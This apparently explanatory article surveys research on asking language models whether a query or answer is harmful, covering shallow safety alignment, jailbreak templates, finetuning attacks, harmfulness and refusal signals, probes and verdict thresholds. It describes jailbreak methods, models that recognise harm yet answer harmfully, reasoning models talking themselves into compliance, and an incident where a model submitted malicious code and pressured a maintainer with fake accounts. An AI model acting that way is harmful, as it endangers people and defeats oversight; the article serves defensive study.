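# Asking a language model whether a query or answer is harmful: how the self-check works and when training makes it reliable

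## What a self-check is and why a model might need one

A self-check is a safety measure for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before or after the model answers a user, software asks it whether the user's message or the answer is harmful, then uses the reply to decide whether to show the user the answer. The software always asks a fixed question, called the check question, such as "Is this query harmful or harmless?"

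A language model can write a harmful answer and still recognize it as harmful when given the separate task of judging it. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) disguised harmful requests, including one for instructions on making explosives, and got GPT 3.5 to answer them. They then showed each answer to a second instance of GPT 3.5 and asked whether the text was harmful. The second instance classified nearly every harmful answer as harmful.

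### Why a model writes what it would flag

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the tokens the model has just produced.

Developers first train a base model, which only continues text. It will often continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two base models the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B for 85.4%.

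Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further, usually starting with supervised finetuning. They collect prompts with the answers they want and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. Refusal training applies the same procedure to harmful prompts, with refusals as the wanted answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward score pushes it towards the better ones. This works well on plain requests. The chat versions of the two models gave harmful output for 0% and 2.1% of the same instructions.

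The problem is that safety training seems to act mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers on the benchmark with one of two stock refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues then took the base models, which had no safety training, and forced their answers to begin with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. Changing a handful of opening tokens could therefore produce most of the measured benefit of safety training. Along a harmful answer, the predictions of the base and chat models also differ sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. (This was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.) Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

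After the opening of an answer, a chat model behaves much like a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer. Phute and colleagues attribute this behavior to coherence, since a model trained to produce probable text tends to keep the tone in which an answer began.

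Training does little to counter that tendency. People refuse at the start of an answer, and hardly anyone would write a training example that gives half the instructions and then stops. Reinforcement learning doesn't help either, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) argues that there is another cause. To keep a model useful, developers penalise changes that move it far from its earlier behaviour, and this favours small edits at the few positions in an answer where they matter most.

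Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusals on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, from about 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer openings, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treated shallow alignment as a known property of current models.

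A check question interrupts the answer and gives the model a different task, in which "harmful" is an ordinary next word. For example, when 500 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, Google's Gemma-2-9b-it refused to continue in 0.4% of AdvBench cases. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model whether its previous response was harmful, it identified 99.2% of the responses as harmful.

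A model can also judge an action harmful and still take it when nobody has disguised the request. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other providers' models. This case involved actions rather than chat answers, so it is weak evidence about refusals. But because the model's judgment often did not stop it from attacking, software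 has to ask for that judgment and act on the reply.

### Where the check sits

There are three points at which software can ask.

- **Query check.** The software adds the check question to the user's message before the model starts its answer. If the verdict is "harmful", the user gets a fixed refusal and the model writes nothing. Otherwise the model answers as usual.
- **Response check.** The model finishes its answer, and the software holds the text back while it asks about it. It then releases the answer or replaces it with a refusal.
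- **Partial-response check.** The software pauses the model partway through an answer and asks about the text so far. After a "harmless" verdict the model carries on until the next pause. After a "harmful" one it stops, and in the design of Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, the user is left with the part already written plus a safety reminder.

A query check uses the least computation on harmful traffic, because the model doesn't generate an answer to a blocked query. But it relies only on the user's wording, which an attacker disguises. A response check examines the answer, where the harm is visible, but the user has to wait for the check to finish. If the service instead shows the answer word by word as the model writes it, harmful text may reach the user before the check is done, a problem that Zhang and colleagues raise about guard models. A guard model is a separate model trained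 only to classify queries or responses as safe or unsafe. Checking partial responses shortens the exposure but requires running the check several times.

A check in any position can be used with or without training. A prompt-only check asks the question of a model that has never been trained on it. Check training is supervised finetuning on examples that pair the check question with the correct verdict.

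NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this kind of detection among the defences against misuse, but cautions that detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. This caution applies especially to a self-check, in which a model monitors itself.

### The attacks a check has to face

A jailbreak, in NIST's definition, is an attack through the prompt that aims to get round restrictions on a model's output. Many jailbreaks use an attack template, a fixed wording that the attacker wraps around any harmful query. Jiang and Pan test four:

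- direct, which is the bare harmful query with no disguise;
- prefix injection, which pushes the model to open its answer with agreement;
- refusal suppression, which tells the model not to refuse;
- role play, which gives the model a persona at odds with its safety rules.

Prefix injection and refusal suppression closely fit the account of shallow alignment. Safety training mostly affects how a response opens, and prefix injection makes a compliant opening more likely while refusal suppression makes a refusing one less likely. NIST classes both, along with role play, as attacks that pit a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe.

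A template counts as "seen" if it appeared in the model's safety training and "unseen" otherwise. In Jiang and Pan's experiments, only the direct template is seen. NIST also describes a different family of attacks, which put a request into a form that the model can read but its safety training did not cover, such as an encoding or a less common language. None of the four templates does this, so a good result on them is weak evidence about how the model handles such attacks. Testing on a fixed list of prompts is also no substitute for testing against an adaptive attacker, who retries and revises against the defended system.

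Some attackers can also change the model itself. Many companies let customers upload data to finetune a model, and in a finetuning attack the upload includes harmful examples. Qi and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The changes were largest at the first few tokens of the answer.

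Ordinary customers can do milder damage by accident when they fine-tune a model. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on grade-school mathematics. Its mathematics score rose from 20.32% to 33.39%, but the share of 400 plainly worded harmful queries that drew harmful answers also rose, from 2.75% to 11.00%.

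### How to count successes and errors

Suppose a query check runs on five harmful and five harmless queries, and flags four of the harmful ones and one of the harmless ones. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items flagged, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, here 1 out of 5, or 20%.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful queries that end in a harmful answer reaching the user. In the example, one of the five harmful queries got past the check. The attack success rate is 20% if the model answers that query and 0% if the model refuses it unprompted, even though the check performed the same in both cases. A low attack success rate can therefore be partly due to the model's own refusals.

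The attack success rate also doesn't measure how many harmless queries are blocked. A check that flags everything has an attack success rate of 0% but makes the service useless. Even a small false positive rate matters when harmful queries are rare. If 10 queries in 10,000 are harmful, a check with a false positive rate of 1% blocks about 100 harmless queries to catch at most 10 harmful ones.

A person or program also has to decide which answers count as harmful. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as successful attacks. Jiang and Pan used a moderation model that classifies outputs as harmful or harmless. To test for refusal partway through an answer, Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. An answer that GPT-4 rates 4 is a failed attack under Lyu and colleagues' rule but could easily count as a successful one under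 another, so percentages from different papers are not exactly comparable.

### Earlier work on self-evaluation

Researchers were asking models about machine-written text before ChatGPT existed. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, gave a model a sentence followed by a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text contained a threat. They did not wait for a written reply. They read off the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next token and computed a score:

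P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A score above a chosen threshold counted as a positive verdict. They called the procedure self-diagnosis, even when one model judged another's output.

GPT-2 models generated the test sentences. For each of six attributes, including toxicity, threats and profanity, Schick and colleagues took the 10,000 sentences that Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated highest and the 10,000 it rated lowest. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 reached 87.3%. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because a test built from the two extremes contains few borderline sentences. The labels are also imperfect, since Perspective's toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings in an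 earlier small sample.

Changing the question's wording had fairly little effect on larger models, but removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" badly hurt almost every model's performance. Schick and colleagues also noted that text must exist before anyone can ask about it, a limit that response checks share. They argued that generating sentences and discarding the bad ones would be wasteful, and wouldn't help with a model that constantly produces bad text. So they turned to a method that lowers the probability of unwanted words during writing.

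Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested self-checks for truth instead of toxicity. They used Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it its own answer as a "proposed answer" and asked whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". The largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when P(True) was above 50% than they were overall, and in almost all cases larger models were better at evaluating their own answers.

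Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the scores clustered near 50% and were poorly calibrated. (In a calibrated model, answers that score 70% are right about 70% of the time.) Models also had more trouble judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere, and models of every size found smaller models' answers easier to sort. A likely reason is that the same weights write and judge the answer, so a mistake that seemed plausible the first time seems plausible again. This may matter less for judging harm than for judging truth, because a model can write a harmful answer without being mistaken about anything.

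Kadavath and colleagues also had the model judge a question before any answer existed, as a query check does. They sampled 30 answers to each question in a trivia set and finetuned the model, with an extra output added, to predict how often it would be right. They call this score P(IK), for "I know". They then measured how often a question the model can answer scores higher than one it cannot, where guessing gives 0.5. After training on trivia alone, the largest model reached 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training raised the story-completion figure to 0.853.

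## Whether models recognise harm that they fail to refuse

A model that answers a disguised harmful query may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. Jiang and Pan argue that models can already recognise disguised harmful queries, but that existing defences fail to activate this ability. If so, a check question only has to elicit a judgement that the model already makes; otherwise, developers have to train the model to make it. Researchers have tested the claim by examining the numbers that a model computes while it reads a query, and by comparing a model's verdict on a query with its answer to the same query.

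### Hidden states, directions and probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's hidden state or embedding. Each layer adjusts these numbers using information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state of a query's last token can carry information about the whole query.

A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model represents harmful and harmless queries differently, their points should fall in different regions. To find the difference, researchers usually run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the hidden states of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

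direction = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Researchers can then measure how strongly a new prompt's hidden state points along this direction. They can also add the direction to the hidden states while the model runs, called steering, and see whether the output changes. Steering gives better evidence than measurement because it tests whether the model uses the information as well as whether the information is present.

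A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model's weights. It learns whatever boundary best separates the two sets of training examples. That boundary may reflect differences between the sets that have nothing to do with harm.

### Disguised queries in the embedding space

Jiang and Pan plotted query embeddings from a safety-trained model using t-SNE, which flattens points from many dimensions onto a page while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. Harmful queries in all four templates, including the three unseen ones, sat apart from the harmless queries. This result went against their expectation that the attack templates work by making harmful queries look harmless to the model.

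They then built a classifier from a second language model and one extra layer that outputs a harmfulness score. They trained it on undisguised harmful queries and on harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Across three models and four templates, the attack success rate ranged from 0.1% to 8.1%, and it was 1.1% or lower in 11 of the 12 combinations. The 8.1% came from LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. One of the paper's tables lists it under refusal suppression and another under role play. The figures for the other two models are also swapped, so the first table probably has these two headings reversed and the 8.1% probably belongs to role play.

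So a classifier trained only on direct queries also caught disguised ones, which refusal training on direct queries had failed to achieve. But Jiang and Pan describe training the classifier as a whole, which may have changed the language model inside it as well as the extra layer. If so, the result is weaker evidence of what the original model already represented.

The more serious objection is that a model unable to recognise harm could still separate the harmful queries in the plots from the harmless ones by topic. The harmless queries came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SST2 (sentences from film reviews) and AGNews (news articles). A mathematics problem differs from a request for help with a crime in subject, vocabulary and form. A harder test would use harmless queries that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program.

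### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test by studying chat models' mistakes. A chat model's input has a few formatting tokens after the user's message. Models refused harmful instructions much less often without these tokens, which suggested that refusal partly forms at those tokens. The researchers therefore compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

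At each position they located two clusters, one for harmful instructions the model refused and one for harmless instructions it accepted. Then they added the model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused. None of the instructions used a jailbreak.

At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model had accepted lay closer to the other harmful ones, and harmless instructions that it had refused lay closer to the other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, these mistakes grouped by whether the model had accepted or refused them. The grouping by harm partly answers the objection about topic, since models often refuse a harmless instruction because it sounds like a harmful one. However, among neighbouring token positions, only the last token of the instruction showed this grouping.

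Subtracting the cluster averages gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Steering along either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone could not show that the directions do different things.

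To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task. They added a question to each instruction, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that recognises a prompt as harmful produces words of refusal in an ordinary chat, but here it has to produce a word of agreement.

- When they steered a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly".
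- When they steered it along the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No".
- In Zhao and colleagues' example of a harmful instruction, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction also produced "No".

The refusal direction therefore seems to promote refusal words whatever they mean in context. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" here answers the question and is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may indeed be shallow, triggering refusal words without any broader decision to decline.

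The added question is effectively a check question, so the experiment is direct evidence that a model's verdict depends on a harmfulness signal that is partly independent of refusal. It also reveals a risk in questions where "No" means harmless, because a strong refusal signal could lead the model to answer "No" about harmful content.

Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals on successful jailbreaks, which used adversarial suffixes (strings of text added to the end of a query), persuasion or templates. The jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. They also found that finetuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Their project page reports little effect on the refusal signal too, but the conference abstract makes this claim only for the harmfulness signal.

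Latent Guard builds on these findings by classifying a query according to the cluster that its hidden state falls into. On prompts that had already jailbroken the model, it did about as well as Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, or better, across the types of jailbreak. On persuasion prompts against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, so a guard built from examples of one kind of harm may miss another.

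### Attacks that suppress the harmfulness signal

A year later, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that some attacks hide the harm as well. They worked mainly with the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and computed the two directions from 300 harmful AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless chat prompts. They then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak after the model had read the prompt but before it began to answer.

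| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona the model is told to adopt | Present | Suppressed |
| Request reworded by another model | Suppressed | Present |
| Request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only the persona attack fits the explanation that the model recognises harm but fails to refuse. The result for reworded requests is puzzling because the model answered them even though the refusal signal was present. Evidently, a strong refusal signal at one token position does not guarantee a refusal.

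For two of the attacks, the harmfulness signal returned once the model started to answer. Chua and colleagues averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each answer. For the persona and reworded prompts, these averages were much like those for other harmful answers. Answers to the code prompts showed a weaker signal, and elsewhere in the paper Chua and colleagues describe them as clustering with harmless text. A check on the query might therefore miss a reworded request that a check on the answer would catch, and both checks might miss the code prompts.

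They also tried to turn recognition into refusal. Their finetuning method, HARC, trains a model to activate both directions whenever a prompt is harmful. If p_harm and p_ref measure how strongly the hidden states point along the two directions and m is a target level, the method minimises

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

on harmful prompts. The penalty reaches zero only when both signals are at or above the target. On harmless prompts the method penalises any activation of either signal, and it applies the same kind of penalty to the opening of the answer.

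| Attack success rate | Llama-3.1-8B before | after | Qwen-2.5-7B before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four attacks | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| Reworded requests | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Code disguise | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |

The method did least against the code disguise, where there was little harmfulness signal to strengthen. This fits the idea that it activates existing recognition but can't create it. The pattern was less clear in Llama-3.1-70B, where the code disguise's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%. Ordinary supervised finetuning on the same data also cut the success rate of reworded requests on the smaller Llama model to 4.7%, but it led the model to refuse 23.9% of harmless look-alike prompts, compared with 3.5% for HARC.

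An attacker who could finetune the model defeated HARC with about 160 harmful examples. If Zhao and colleagues are right about hostile finetuning, such an attack would break the link between the harmfulness signal and refusal but leave the signal itself largely in place.

### Models that flag a prompt and answer it anyway

A simpler way to test whether a model recognises harm that it fails to refuse is to give it the same prompt twice, once to classify and once to answer. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 harmful requests that an automated attack had reworded and hidden inside harmless-looking tasks. GPT judged whether the answers were harmful.

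| Model | Flagged the prompt | Answered safely | Flagged it but answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% |

In both families, the larger model flagged more of the prompts. The larger Llama model also answered more of them harmfully, so flagging more prompts did not make its answers safer. The table shows a gap between the models' verdicts and their answers, but it does not show how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because all 500 prompts were harmful.

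Ding and colleagues also plotted hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Jailbreaks moved harmful requests towards the harmless side of the plot, and adding the classification instruction moved them back. This supports the idea that asking whether a request is harmful activates recognition, provided that harmless prompts don't move just as far with the same instruction.

They also measured attention by deleting input tokens one at a time and recording how much the output changed. They then calculated how much of the original harmful request the 15 most influential tokens covered. For Gemma and Qwen, the share rose from 16% when the model was answering to 33% when it was classifying. For Llama, it rose from 21% to 30%. When a model answers, it seems to be influenced more by the instructions of the surrounding task and less by the harmful request.

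Their defence, SAGE, puts two sets of instructions before every request. One tells the model to look for harmful content, including content hidden inside an innocent task, and the other tells it to refuse if it finds any and to help otherwise. Against seven fixed attacks, the average share of prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 74% to 5% for Gemma, from 67% to 1% for Qwen and from 57% to 1% for Llama.

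Both sets of instructions mattered. With the full defence, Gemma refused every prompt on two of the hardest attacks. Without the instruction to refuse, it did not refuse in 87% of cases. Many of those answers were fairly harmless, with an average rating from GPT-4o of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, but telling a model to look for harm did not reliably make it decline.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can stop considering harm as they reason. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open-weight models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that developers had trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. They gave the models 313 plainly harmful prompts without any jailbreak. Attack success rates were 60% to 95%, compared with under 5% before the reasoning training.

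In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, the model had reasoned its way into helping, for example by assuming that someone asking how to steal credit card details was a security professional testing a shop's defences. In over 85% of the cases where a model did this, its reasoning also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach added a question asking whether the query was safe or unsafe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the prompts unsafe. This test, like those by Ding and colleagues, included no harmless prompts.

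Yong and Bach then measured how individual sentences of reasoning changed the hidden states of one model, s1.1-7B. They used two directions in those states, one for perceived harmfulness, built from answers to a safe-or-unsafe question, and one for compliance. A sentence that excused the request lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9 on their scale and raised compliance by 3.1. When they made the model rewrite that sentence without the excuse, the new version barely changed either measure. Adding the harmfulness direction back after the excuse made the model refuse more often.

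A model's recognition of harm can therefore weaken between reading a request and answering it. A check that runs after the reasoning, with the excuses still in the context, might be more lenient than one that runs before it.

Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised refusals above 95%. About 37% of the retrained model's safe outputs still contained excuses in their reasoning, but the model refused anyway because it had become less compliant.

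### Probes that learn surface patterns

The reliability of evidence from hidden states depends on the method used to read them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token of a query in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were over 98% accurate on new queries from the datasets used in training, but many were far less accurate on other datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on familiar data but flagged only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench.

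Wang and colleagues ran several tests to find out what the probes had learned instead of harm.

- They trained a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases and has no access to a language model. On familiar data it usually scored above 95%, so high accuracy there does not require any grasp of harm.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of queries with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama-3.1-8B probe wrongly flagged about 79% of the sanitised AdvBench queries. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probe correctly passed 96%.
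- They tried harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as the one about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

In their plots of hidden states, harmful queries and the sanitised versions of those queries fell in the same clusters. This greatly weakens the evidence from Jiang and Pan's plots, where the harmless queries also differed from the harmful ones in topic and form. Jiang and Pan's classifier did work on new attack templates, but they appear to have drawn its training and test queries from the same collection, so they may never have tested it on a different dataset, which is where these probes failed.

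Later work is more encouraging. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined probes from many layers instead of using only the last layer. They report that their detector generalised better to unseen benchmarks than leading open-source guard models did.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested whether a classification instruction helps a probe detect malicious prompts in datasets it has not seen. They used 13 datasets and three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Asking the model to label the input "malicious" or "benign" raised AUC, the chance that a malicious prompt scores higher than a harmless one, by 3.8 percentage points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose AUC was already close to the maximum.

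Asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" worked about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking the model to classify at all, so a clearer signal after a check question doesn't prove that the question brought out a latent judgement about harm. Naming the real categories did help when David and Fomin set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless prompts were flagged. They do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

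A self-check doesn't depend on a probe, because the model itself gives the verdict. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models to classify queries, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate on the same datasets on which the probes had failed. However, the harmless queries in that test came from two general instruction collections. The test did not include the sanitised queries or the questions with alarming words, so it remains unclear whether a self-check would avoid the probes' false alarms.

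## Wording the question and reading the verdict

Even when a model detects harm, its reply must be in a form that software can act on. The developer decides how to word the check question, whether to put it before or after the text, and how to turn the reply into a decision. These choices can greatly affect accuracy. When Phute and colleagues moved the question from before the text to after it, Llama 2's false positive rate on its own responses fell from 42% to 9%.

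### Two ways to read the reply

The simplest way to read the verdict is to let the model write a reply and search it for the expected words. This works with any model, but some replies don't fit the format. Llama 2 sometimes wrote something other than the two sentences Phute and colleagues had asked it to choose between, so they sorted the replies by hand. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for about 28,800 verdicts in a fixed format and had to exclude 4.6% of them as unreadable. A live service can't exclude replies, so it has to treat an unreadable one as "harmful", which adds false alarms, or as "harmless", which lets some harm through.

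The other way is to ignore the written reply and compare the model's scores for the two answer words. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. The software subtracts one logit from the other:

d = logit("harmful") − logit("harmless")

It can then convert the difference into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Schick and colleagues used this score in a different form. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of −2 gives 12%. The method needs access to the logits, which some commercial services do not provide.

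The option to which a model gives the highest first-token probability can differ from the option in its written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *My Answer is C*, using multiple-choice questions put to chat models. On opinion-survey questions, they differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat, though in far fewer for the 70-billion-parameter version. Often the model had opened with a pleasantry or refused to answer, so its first token was not an answer. Refusals are a particular risk for a check question because it asks about unpleasant text. *My Answer is C* and *Look at the Text* (2024) both recommend inspecting the written answer, partly because it is usually less sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

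A developer can keep the model from opening with pleasantries by writing the start of its reply. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) wrote a structured reply up to the point where the verdict belonged, then read the logits for "Safe" and "Unsafe". Together, the two words typically received almost all of the probability.

The reasoning model QwQ-32B was also asked to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. With its reasoning switched off and the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless items, the logits caught 30.6% of harmful items and the stated numbers caught 10.0%. On five of the nine test sets, the stated numbers caught no harmful items. They probably did worse because models use only a few different numbers, so the threshold can't be finely adjusted.

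### Setting the threshold

With a score in hand, the software flags a text whenever d is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and misses more harm, and lowering it does the reverse. Chegini and colleagues measured this trade-off for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with no training on the check question:

| Harmless items flagged (at most) | Harmful items flagged |
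|---|---|
| 1% | 36.1% |
| 3% | 54.4% |
| 5% | 62.5% |
| 15% | 78.1% |

These are averages over nine sets of prompts and responses. The false positive limit applies to each set separately, so a service that uses one threshold for all its traffic would probably do worse. At the 1% limit, Llama-3-8B flagged 31.8% of harmful items, and the much larger Qwen model did only slightly better.

A written "yes" or "no" gives the developer just one point on this curve. If that point produces too many false alarms, the developer can only reword the question, which may not help.

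### The early result: LLM Self Defense

Phute and colleagues used written verdicts in their experiment. They collected 50 harmful and 50 benign responses from GPT 3.5 and the same number from Llama 2 7B. The harmful ones came from modified AdvBench requests, and for Llama 2 they picked out explicitly harmful responses by hand. Each model then judged its own responses and the other model's.

| Judge | Writer of the text | Question first: harmful / benign flagged | Question last: harmful / benign flagged |
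|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 3.5 | GPT 3.5 | 96% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| GPT 3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 42% | 98% / 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT 3.5 | 100% / 80% | 100% / 38% |

Llama 2 caught about as much harm whether the question came before or after the response, but it raised far more false alarms when the question came first. It even flagged a response about how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model told to look for harm before it reads becomes overcautious.

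Llama 2 also raised far more false alarms about GPT 3.5's text than about its own. Kadavath and colleagues found the opposite when models judged whether answers were true. Those models had more trouble with their own answers. GPT 3.5's benign responses may simply have been harder to judge than Llama 2's.

Phute and colleagues conclude that the check reduces the attack success rate to "virtually 0", but that rate covers only the harmful half of the test. With the question first, Llama 2 caught every harmful response from GPT 3.5 but also flagged four in five of the benign ones. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the test didn't measure how well the check works against an attacker who retries.

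The sample is also small. Even if GPT 3.5 wrongly flagged almost 6% of benign responses in general, it would have a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 50. The reported false positive rate of 9% also suggests that the count left out some replies, since four false alarms among 50 responses would be 8% and five would be 10%.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Half of the responses in that test were harmful. The share is probably much smaller in ordinary use, so a flagged response is less likely to be harmful there.

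Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries, of which 100 are harmful, and its check has Llama 2's better rates, flagging 98% of harmful queries and 9% of harmless ones. It correctly flags 98 harmful queries, but it also flags 8,991 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 98 of the 9,089 flags are correct, or about 1 in 93.

In general, if h is the share of queries that are harmful, then

share of flags that are correct = (TPR × h) / (TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h))

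where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When h is tiny, the false positive rate matters far more than the true positive rate. Catching all 100 harmful queries would add two correct flags, while cutting the false positive rate from 9% to 1% would remove 7,992 false ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, and 50 benign responses are far too few to measure a rate that low.

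At its 1% setting, the Qwen check above would flag about 36 of the harmful queries and 999 of the harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged queries. Refusing them all would annoy users with about a thousand needless refusals. It may be practical to have a slower, more accurate model check them instead.

### PARDEN: asking the model to repeat itself

Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024) argue in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* that a check question is the wrong way to use a chat model's safety training. That training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but not to label text as harmful or harmless. Answering a check question therefore requires the model to give its judgement in a format it was never trained to use, a problem they call domain shift.

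PARDEN instead prompts the model to repeat its own answer. The model should copy a harmless answer and refuse to repeat a harmful one. The software compares the copy with the original using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that equals 1 for identical texts, and blocks the answer if the score is too low. For Llama 2, harmless answers averaged 0.946 and harmful ones 0.435. Repeating only the first 60 tokens gave the best results.

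The researchers tested Llama 2 7B on 552 benign answers and 484 harmful ones that they had checked by hand. They compared PARDEN with the check question from LLM Self Defense, which they placed after the text, reading the verdict from the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". With both thresholds set to catch 90% of harmful answers, the check question flagged 24.8% of benign answers and PARDEN flagged 2.0%. The AUC, which is the chance that a harmful answer scores as more harmful than a benign one, was 0.922 for the check question and 0.958 for PARDEN.

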